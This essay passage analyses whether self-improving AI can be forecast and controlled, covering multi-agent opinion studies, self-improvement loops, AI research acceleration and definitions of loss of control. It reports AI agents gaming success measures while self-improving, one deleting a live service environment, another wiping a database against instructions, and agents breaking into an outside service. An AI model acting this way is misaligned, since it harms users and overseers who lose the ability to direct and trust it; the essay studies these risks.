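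The main cause was the starting score, which averaged 0.94 for the claims used to calibrate the theory but only 0.16 to 0.55 for the four claims the groups debated. In a rough calculation with Fukushima's measured weights, an agent reads 12 messages, and each one for the correct side adds 0.23 while each one for the wrong side subtracts 0.39. Six of each therefore subtract 0.96, which cancels a starting score of 0.94 and leaves the agent undecided. With a starting score between 0.16 and 0.55, the same messages lead the agent to choose the wrong answer 60% to 69% of the time. The theory reproduced the results well when Fukushima gave it each claim's own starting score and left the message weights unchanged, but Fukushima made this change after the results were known.

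The prediction also described where a group would end up after unlimited time, but the groups had only eight rounds. Better scores would not have fixed this. A group moves slowly near a tipping point, so an eight-round test could not have found the tipping point where the theory put it, but this was a smaller problem than the scores. When agents read the fewest messages, an eight-round simulation with the original starting score still predicted a wrong consensus in only 0.1% of the groups that began with few correct agents. The real figure was 75%.

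Fukushima next asked why these groups favoured the wrong side. All four claims were false, so favouring the wrong side also meant agreeing with the claim. Fukushima negated each claim, which made agreement correct. The groups still agreed, and the average share of correct agents at the end rose from 0–43% to 98–100%. These groups were agreeing with the claim as worded, whether or not it was true. Fukushima had recorded the competing predictions for this test in advance, and this time one of them held for every claim.

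The forecasting method did much better on a second model, Qwen3 8B. With eight new claims, each under two limits on reading, it correctly predicted in 15 of the 16 conditions whether the group would always reach the right answer or could also reach the wrong one. Where there was a tipping point in the share of initially correct agents, its predicted and observed values differed by 4 percentage points on average. This test was weaker than the one that failed, because Fukushima had fixed in advance only the rule for choosing the claims. Fukushima made the final predictions after the group runs, though using only single-agent data. Single-agent tests of a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did not show the bias towards agreeing, but Fukushima did not run groups of that model.

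The failure gives premise 2 some support, because it shows that a forecast can go wrong even when the theory of interaction is sound. The forecast failed because the individual agent's response to one set of claims did not carry over to another. Baumann and Starnini's gun post is a similar case. To forecast a group, a developer has to measure its agents on the question the group will face, which is hard for questions that nobody has thought of yet.

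### Learning from the group itself

Another approach is to observe some groups and use them to predict others. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which each agent has its own leaning and is influenced by the agents it communicates with. Given only the agents' initial opinions, the model predicted how opinions would change on questions not used to fit it, and on new kinds of network, better than standard alternatives did.

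The outcomes of these groups were not easy to guess by eye. With two of the four models, about one group in nine lost or reversed its initial majority. Discussion made the agents more accurate on mathematics, but on political statements it often moved them to the right.

El and colleagues attribute the gain in accuracy to agents with the correct answer, whose messages had the most influence in the fitted model. Fukushima reanalysed their data and found no clear difference in influence between correct and incorrect messages for any of the four models. On this reading, the gain comes from the agents' own leaning on each question. Two teams can therefore agree on what a group will do but disagree about why, which matters to anyone who wants to change the result. The first explanation suggests adding well-informed agents, and the second suggests changing the question or the model.

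### Groups that mix models

All the groups so far consisted of copies of one model, but agents with different owners will often run different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three models from the same family play a naming game together. One group, for example, had eight agents each of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each agent started with its memory full of a meaningless label that was specific to its model. In all seven families tested, the most capable model's label won most often. When only two models competed, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of the time. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the games, which is not far from chance.

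Minegishi and colleagues suggest that a larger model has a stronger tendency to repeat whatever is most common in its memory. Its agents therefore keep saying their own label for longer, while the other agents switch to it. If this holds more widely, a forecaster would only need to know which model in a group is the strongest.

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When the two disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation and decided again. Small models were often as persuasive as large ones from the same family. The outcome depended more on how easily the model deciding again changed its answer than on which model it was paired with.

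Across all the models and tasks, models that answered more consistently on their own tended to be more easily swayed by other models. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer ten times out of ten for 99.95% of the sarcasm texts, yet it was the most easily swayed. Testing Gemma alone would have made it look almost perfectly predictable, but would not have predicted how it responds to one message from another model. Testing groups of identical agents would not have been enough either, because some models were more easily swayed by a different model than by a copy of themselves, and others less easily.

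The two studies are compatible, since one measured many rounds of a game with no right answer and the other measured a single exchange of reasons about a real text. But a rule that predicts which model prevails in one setting may fail in the other, so Laustsen and colleagues recommend testing models in the combinations in which they will work.

### When a group is easier to predict than its members

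In these experiments, a group was more predictable than its members when it was large, its agents' random choices were mostly independent, and their responses consistently moved the group towards one result. Under these conditions, the randomness averages out. An insurer relies on the same effect to predict roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. This is outcome prediction, which does not require knowing what a particular agent will do at a particular moment.

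This advantage disappears near a tipping point. In Baumann and Starnini's theory, an error in the measured response is multiplied by 1/(1 − g), where g is the number of further sharers that each extra sharer causes. The error doubles when g is 0.5 and becomes 20 times as large when g is 0.95. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when it is unclear whether something will spread at all, and people often want forecasts most in those cases.

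The successful forecasts from single agents also relied on the agents choosing between two options, so researchers could describe the whole response to each situation with one probability. An agent that writes software or negotiates a contract may not meet this condition, since it has no short list of possible actions. Free text does not always prevent forecasting, however. Fukushima's agents wrote messages in their own words, and the theory still worked on the second model while counting each message only as for or against. Flint and colleagues also found that larger groups became more predictable when agents gave short reasons for their choices.

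Memory is a harder problem. The agents of De Marzo and colleagues and of Baumann and Starnini had none, and Fukushima's read only the latest messages. Flint and colleagues' agents remembered five interactions, which gave only 1,365 possible memory states, so the researchers could measure them all. With a memory of ten interactions there would be about 1.4 million states, and with 20 there would be more than a trillion. An agent that keeps notes for weeks could be in more states than anyone could test. Researchers would have to find a few features of the history that matter, and they could miss one, as earlier researchers missed the number of contacts.

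The models also stayed the same throughout these studies. A response function describes one model with one set of instructions, and the studies give little reason to expect it to hold for a different model or different instructions. On the pair "her" and "his", models that seemed alike when tested alone led their groups to opposite results. If a company replaces the model behind its agents, or the agents rewrite their own instructions, someone has to measure the response function again before relying on the forecast.

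## What self-improvement does to a forecast

Premise 3 is that self-improvement changes systems faster than people can measure them. The speeds of change and measurement both vary widely. An agent can rewrite its notes between customers, while a company needs months to develop a new model. Tests can take from an afternoon to a few months.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

People use the word "self-improvement" for four processes, which differ in what changes, how often it changes and who has to agree.

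| Kind | What changes | How often | Who approves a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edits its memory or tools | Notes, instructions, small programs | As often as every task | Usually nobody |
| Agent rewrites its own code | The program that directs the model | Every round of a search | An automated test |
| Model trains on its own output | The model's parameters | Every training run | Mostly automated checks |
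| AI does the research for its successor | Potentially everything | Every few months | The company's staff |

When an agent edits its memory or tools, its underlying model does not change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a programming agent called Live-SWE-agent that changes its own tools while repairing software. Earlier tests of the model are still valid after such a change, but earlier tests of the agent may not be, and the agent's response function may also have changed. Suppose every agent in a group writes in its notes that the others are usually right, and this raises their majority force from 0.9 to 1.2. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a group that previously could not reach agreement would now drift to a split of about 83% to 17%, even though no model was retrained.

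The idea of an agent that rewrites its own code goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one until language-model agents became powerful enough. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced the proof with testing. Its system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects some of them to produce new agents by editing their own code, then archives some of the new agents and discards the rest. A test shows that a new agent can do certain tasks, whereas a proof of the kind Gumbau Mezquita discusses would cover everything the agent might do.

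The Darwin Gödel Machine has fixed rules for choosing which agents to modify and which to keep, so researchers know how the search will proceed even if they can't predict what it will find. Some other systems, such as Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit their own improvement procedure, so forecasters can rely on less of the system staying the same.

Training a model on its own output changes the model, so every earlier response function describes a different model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* defines this self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation or correction, in which each round builds on the last. The model can write its own training problems or select its training data. In one project the survey describes, a program chose which web pages to collect by scoring their likely value for training. It achieved over 95% of the performance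 of an ideal selection while visiting only 21% of the pages.

The largest change comes when AI does the research for its successor, but this is also the easiest change to plan for, because a company knows when it is about to release a new model and can repeat its tests first. An agent can edit its notes without anyone being warned, so small changes like this may be the ones that most often leave people relying on an out-of-date measurement.

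### Drift that each test misses

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for when an agent's self-improvement goes wrong. The paper examined changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out its steps) and found harmful results from all four, even in agents built on leading models. Some agents became less safe as they improved, some learned to game the measure of success while deployed, and some created or reused insecure tools.

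The customer-service assistant from the first section could misevolve in this way without anyone attacking it. It accurately notes each time that a customer who got a refund left a high rating, and it starts refunding people who only had a question. A test on its first day would not reveal the problem, because the assistant would have no notes yet. The researchers tried to prevent misevolution by changing the agents' prompts, which helped somewhat but fell far short of a solution.

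Drift can also pass from one generation of models to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's worry that, if models build their own successors, a rare fault in a model's goals could become more common and harder to understand with each generation, until people can no longer control the models. Testers might miss such a rise. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, and each new version does so 1.5 times as often as the last. The median error in OpenAI's forecasts of such rates was also a factor of 1.5, so a developer who forecast each version's rate and compared it with the previous version's might dismiss every rise as forecast error. After ten versions, the rate would be 58 times as high, or about one in 173.

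This happens only if something consistently raises the rate. If the rate were equally likely to rise or fall by a factor of 1.5 each time, the typical change after ten versions would be only a factor of about 3.6. A self-improvement loop can consistently raise the rate if it rewards the misbehaviour, as the high ratings do for the assistant. Developers can guard against slow drift by comparing every version with the first one as well as the last, and by counting what happens in real use, provided they count the right behaviour.

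### How much of the research AI does

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, total agent time had been below human time. Agent hours are a poor measure of output, since an agent may spend a day on something a person would have skipped. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention in over half of cases.

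Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes two more results on what agents can do. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another project, agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, using a problem and scoring rules set by people. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

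Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful path, then asked models what they would have done instead. A judge that knew how the session ended preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This shows improvement from one model to the next, but it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

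METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

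The cause is also in dispute. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which train by working through problems at length. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that change. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 was about the same size, so it may have come from the same change in training, made later. In that case the rate of improvement could have stepped up just once, whereas if AI labour caused the jump, better models should cause more acceleration.

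Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives part of the credit to computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli is concerned with the computers that researchers use for experiments. He uses the model

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. By a rough calculation, this would cut AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and says this result doesn't depend on the exact equation. One could object that Anthropic had a reason to buy the extra computers only because AI was producing more ideas to test.

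*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published in December 2026, reports that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had generally estimated. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that as AI takes over more research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, according to the Chinese article *Anthropic says most Claude models this year used under 10²⁶ FLOPs in training* (IT Home, 2026). Forecasts based on chip counts could miss this acceleration.

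OpenAI's data contain a similar surprise. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's codebase. From 2022 to early 2026, the models' loss on this test fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Scaling laws forecast loss very well for a given training method, but they don't predict when researchers will find a better one.

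### A small change in an exponent

To see what such a feedback loop could do to a long-range forecast, let A be the capability of the AI systems that do the research, on a scale where A is 1 today. A simple model of the feedback is

dA/dt = kAʳ.

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The number k sets the starting speed, and r determines how strongly progress speeds up further progress. If r is 1, A grows exponentially and always takes the same time to double. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each one takes less time. For any r other than 1, the solution is

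A = (1 − (r − 1)kt)^(−1/(r − 1)).

The table uses k = 0.5 a year.

| Years from now | r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 9.3 | 12 | 18 | 32 |
| 9 | 41 | 90 | 395 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 | infinite |

At r = 1.2, the bracket in the solution is 1 − 0.1t, which reaches zero after ten years, and the solution becomes infinite. At r = 1.1, this happens after 20 years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something the model leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have to slow the growth before then.

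After two years, the curves for r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 differ by only about 11%, so a capability test with an error of that size could not distinguish them. By year ten they differ by a factor of 18. METR's estimates of one company's acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis, so nobody can measure r to within 0.1 from data like these. The model's one-year forecast of capability is good, because all four curves are then within 4% of one another, but its ten-year forecast is nearly useless.

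### Estimates and bottlenecks

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a common way to estimate which side of the threshold we are on, which is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs such as labour. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a company can reach the same performance with less computation. Davidson also calls this ratio r, though it is a different number from the exponent above. Its threshold is also 1, and above that AI systems could improve faster and faster even on a fixed stock of computers.

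Estimates of the ratio's numerator vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older finding that the computation needed to reach a given capability level fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but it includes reductions in the computation needed to reach levels that other models have already reached. If research inputs grow fourfold a year, Davidson's ratio is about 0.8 with the threefold estimate, 1.3 with the sixfold one and between 2 and 3 with MIRI's, so the model predicts an explosion with the last two estimates but not with the first.

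One objection is that these estimates are too high because many new algorithms help large models more than small ones. In a made-up example of Davidson's, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Companies have been making their training runs larger every year, which makes earlier ideas look more valuable than they were. They could not keep enlarging their training runs during an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

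Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure efficiency every few months, before training runs have grown much. In another invented example, the usual calculation gives a 3.3-fold gain in a year, while one that holds computation fixed gives 2.5-fold. The second gain is about a quarter smaller on a logarithmic scale. This difference is modest, but it would lower a ratio of 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the threshold. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

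A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow the loop. If AI produces many more ideas than the computers can test, most of the ideas will wait. Estimates of how much faster labour would have to become to double overall progress differ by a factor of more than ten. In a July note published by METR (2026), one researcher guessed 3.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 5, and gives about 8 as its reading of what the AI Futures Project's model implies. It also quotes Anthropic's view that the speed-up would have to be roughly ten times what the company observes. Redwood Research takes this to mean about 40, and doubts it. The next table converts each figure into an exponent on labour, as in Tadepalli's equation, with computing power held fixed.

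| Estimate | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Exponent on labour | Progress if labour is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR note | 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 0.43 | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 0.33 | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic | 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

They do not all define labour in the same way, so the comparison is rough. If AI supplied all the research labour, the exponent on labour would become one part of r in the growth model, and the other part would reflect whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. The highest and lowest exponents differ by 0.36, which is more than the range from 0.9 to 1.2 in the growth table. Disagreement about this bottleneck is therefore enough to switch the model's forecast between slowing growth and an explosion.

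Data may be a bottleneck too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An AI that could invent better designs but couldn't find better text would be working on the smaller source of these gains. But models already help choose and write training data. The experiments were also very small by current standards and covered only the first stage of training.

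Anthropic considers it possible but unlikely that progress will stall for lack of computing power, energy or research judgement. It argues that most advances come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Beyond a year, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says it is hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out, and calls the evidence patchy because almost all of it comes from what companies choose to release. A joint statement by the leaders of several AI companies, reproduced in the newsletter Import AI, also says it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress, and warns that development could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems."

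### Whether measurement can keep up

METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If A grew exponentially with k = 0.5, it would rise by about 11% in that time, so the assessment would still be useful when published. With r = 1.2, A would double in less than eleven weeks from about year 8.4 onward, and an assessment of that length would then describe a system at most half as capable as the current one by the time it was published. In this model, premise 3 is false for years and then becomes true quite suddenly.

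Public reviews of AI risk already show signs of falling behind the models they assess. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic says that the length of task its models can complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued, the length nearly doubled in those 16 weeks, though Anthropic's staff did not have to wait for publication.

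Tests also become less useful as models improve, because a test that every new model passes can't show which of them is improving fastest. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, the success rate rose from about 20% to nearly 100% in 15 months. METR had too few longer tasks to find the limit of Mythos Preview, so it could say only that the model could work on tasks of "at least" 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

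Measurement can speed up as well. METR used AI for much of the data analysis in its assessment, and OpenAI's deployment simulations let the company test a model before anyone uses it. But a company that relies on AI to test its models also has to check the AI that does the testing, which may change with every release.

Developers can also slow the systems' improvement so that measurement can keep up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits to how low their models' loss can go, and not cross each limit until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan supports shared measures for pacing but points out drawbacks in using loss. Loss measures a model after its first stage of training, so it misses what the model learns in the later stage, when it practises solving problems and writing code. Under such an agreement, whether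 premise 3 holds would depend partly on what companies decide and whether they keep to it.

### Systems that adapt to one another

So far, one system has changed while everything around it stayed the same. Suppose instead that two shops each have an agent that adjusts the shop's price every week in response to the other shop's price the week before. If one shop's price moves $10 away from its usual level, the other shop's agent moves its price by $10 times some number s the next week.

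An agent tested against a fixed rival moves once, by $12 if s = 1.2, and then stops. But when both agents are adapting, the gap between them is multiplied by s every week. After ten weeks it shrinks to about $1 at s = 0.8 and grows to about $62 at s = 1.2. Self-improvement can also change s. An agent that learns to react more sharply could turn a shrinking gap into a growing one, even though it would behave only a little differently against a fixed rival. Pairs of learners can also become chaotic, as Sato and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players show.

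Researchers have observed milder forms of this. The agents in Anthropic's supervision project shared their findings while they worked, so each one's next experiment could depend on what the others had just learned. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses shared experience to improve a group of agents. These agents work towards a common goal, and in games with many players, common interests tend to produce stable outcomes, though several are often possible.

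A measurement of how two systems interact can also become meaningless when both systems change. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Engineers wrote the code in those incidents, but Claude now writes most of the company's code. A new version of Claude may make different mistakes from a person, and a reviewer built on the same version may be better or worse at spotting them. The old figure of one third therefore doesn't show what share of bugs the new reviewer would catch.

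People adapt too. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend sessions where colleagues help with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding these sessions. If the agents became unavailable, those researchers would not simply go back to working as they did in 2025. An estimate of how much AI speeds up research compares work with AI to work without it, and how people would work without it is also changing.

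The clearest measured example began on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers gave 17.2% more to other models, which made up for about 85% of the reduction and left the total almost unchanged. A forecaster who assumed that everything else would stay the same would have expected a large fall in the total.

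None of these cases involves rival agents repeatedly improving against each other, where the models predict the worst instability. An experiment could test for this instability directly by having two teams let their agents take turns learning from each other's latest version. Forecasters would predict the next ten rounds using only the results of tests against a frozen rival.

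## Control, and whether it depends on prediction

Premise 4 is that people cannot control what they cannot predict. Whether this is true depends on what control means. The best-known definitions of loss of control differ on how bad the situation must be and whether people can recover from it.

### What counts as losing control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review prepared for governments, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses that wording. If people could stop a runaway system only by switching off a country's data centres for a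 month, they would have a clear but ruinous path to regaining control. This would count as loss of control under the new definition and arguably not under the old one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control much more broadly than the Safety Report does, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything. This fits the European definition because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it does not fit the Safety Report's because people easily regained control.

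Stix and colleagues propose rating such events by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They call an event a "deviation" if it does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control if it does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control if it is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

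A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. The least expensive would cost about $30 billion, far above the $1.4 billion upper limit of the review's "deviation" band, so these scenarios give little guidance on smaller losses such as a wiped database. The review also used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so a blackout that cost $30 billion in a day and a fraud that cost $30 billion over ten years would appear at the same point on its graph.

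*Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, which can build up through drift and dependency without any single decisive event. Most of these definitions leave open whether control requires prediction. One exception is in a 2025 US Senate bill, quoted by Stix and colleagues, whose definition includes AI systems that behave "in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". This wording, like the definition Uuk and colleagues use, makes premise 4 at least partly true by definition.

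### Control as setting and reaching goals

To test whether control depends on prediction, we need a definition of control that does not already mention prediction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that writers on the subject often discuss losing control without first defining control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. Under this definition, someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow does not control the sun, because it will rise anyway. Someone who wins the lottery does not control it either, because nobody can win it reliably.

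This definition requires us to specify who controls which goal. A shepherd with a dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep. Similarly, a company might control what a thousand agents produce without controlling each step they take. Every seller in a market might also control its own agent while nobody controls the price.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes "control inversion", in which AI comes to control the people who were meant to control it. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, because AI disrupts something they depend on.

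In their account, control has four requirements, one of which is the ability to set and change goals. A tourist who learns that the road to the airport is blocked may lose the whole holiday if they cannot change their route or flight. An AI agent can also change goals that its owner wanted to keep. Chin and colleagues cite a case from December 2025 in which an agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote the software environment of an Amazon cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

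Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. A loop can fail even if its sensors and machinery work. If someone puts a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, the system picks up its own output and amplifies it repeatedly until it howls. The drivers in the two-road game had a similar problem, since they all reacted correctly to the previous day's traffic and together made the traffic worse.

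The third requirement is "requisite variety", a term from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. A system must have enough different responses, and they must be strong and fast enough, to counter the disturbances it meets. Suppose a room loses heat each hour equal to a tenth of the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. To stay at 20°C, it needs

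heating per hour = 0.1 × (20 − outdoor temperature).

A heater that can add 3 degrees an hour will hold the room at 20°C in any weather down to −10°C. At −20°C, the room would need 4 degrees an hour to stay at 20°C, so the heater runs constantly and the room settles at 10°C. The thermostat also has to take readings often enough. If it takes only one a day and it is 0°C outside, the room can cool to below 2°C between readings. The owner doesn't have to forecast tomorrow's weather, but whoever chose the heater had to know roughly how cold it gets.

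Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could cope with a blizzard will still fail if its owner has capped its power to save fuel. Similarly, a company may be able to shut down its agents but unwilling to do so because it would lose sales.

AI can create more disturbances than people can handle, as when courts receive large numbers of fake documents that take far longer to check than to produce. It can also weaken people's ability to respond. In one experiment that Chin and colleagues describe, people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%.

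The last requirement is that the goals of a system's parts fit the goal of the whole. Chin and colleagues give the example of two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs responded to each other until one book cost more than $23 million. Suppose one program always matches its rival's price and the other always charges 25% more. A $50 book then passes $23 million after 59 rounds. Each program follows its owner's rule exactly, but neither owner can sell the book at that price.

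None of the four requirements involves predicting each act of the thing being controlled, but "reliably" does involve predicting the outcome, because if you reliably achieve a goal, you can expect in advance to achieve it. This prediction often depends on control, which is the reverse of what the premise assumes. For example, we can predict that an office will be at 20°C next Tuesday because it has a working thermostat, whereas without one we would need a weather forecast.

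### How control and prediction come apart

The thermostat shows that control is possible without predicting the disturbances. Prediction is also possible without control, since astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead but nobody can delay it. The table gives AI examples of all four combinations of predictability and control, for individual and aggregate behaviour.

| | Controlled | Not controlled |
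|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Individual: a model that sorts letters makes the same few mistakes every day, and staff correct them. Aggregate: the owner of a large group of identical agents knows which label they will settle on, and can change it by rewording the options. | Individual: a developer has published a model's parameters and knows which harmful requests it will answer, but cannot recall the copies. Aggregate: rival sellers' pricing agents settle on a high price that a regulator foresees but has no power to lower. |
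| Unpredictable | Individual: nobody can foresee how an agent will look for a proof, but a computer check rejects every invalid one. Aggregate: nobody can foresee how a thousand agents will divide up a long proof, but the same check applies to the result. | Individual: Kiro deletes the environment of a live service, and Amazon loses control of that service for hours. Aggregate: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI temporarily loses control of what they do. |

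Each example's place in the table depends on the goal. In the proof examples, a mathematician controls whether an invalid proof gets accepted, but not whether the agents find a valid one by Friday or how much they spend on computing. If the goal were to meet a deadline, the mathematician's case would belong in a different cell.

If the examples of unpredictable but controlled behaviour are right, premise 4 is false as a general rule. The automatic pause in the 2010 Flash Crash is another partial example, because it helped stop a fall in one market that no one had forecast. The examples of predictable but uncontrolled behaviour do not contradict the premise, but they show that better forecasts would not be enough to keep AI under control.

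Proofs are an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can check a finished proof completely, using little computation. Nobody has a comparable check for legal advice, a negotiation or a plan to reorganise a hospital. The examples show that people can control some unpredictable AI systems, but they don't show how many.

### Whether a regulator needs a model

A theorem also seems to support premise 4. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to prove that anything that successfully regulates a system must model it. If so, controlling a superintelligence would seem to require a model of it, and Yampolskiy argues that no person could have a precise one.

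In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this variation by the entropy

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose that half of all days are cold and half are mild, and that the room reaches the following temperatures.

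| | Heating off | Heating on |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 10°C | 20°C |
| Mild day | 20°C | 30°C |

If a coin toss decides whether the heating is on, the room is at 10°C a quarter of the time, 20°C half the time and 30°C a quarter of the time. The entropy of the temperature is 1.5 bits. If the heating is on only on cold days, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. If a regulator's different responses to the same state led to different outcomes, shifting a little probability from a less common outcome to a more common one would reduce the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator could not have been optimal. If its different responses all led to the same outcome, it could drop all but one of them without doing any worse, which would make it simpler.

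The "model" in the theorem is just this rule connecting states to responses. In the example, the rule is that the heating is on when it is cold and off when it is mild. The rule includes no forecast and does not have to describe how heat moves through a building.

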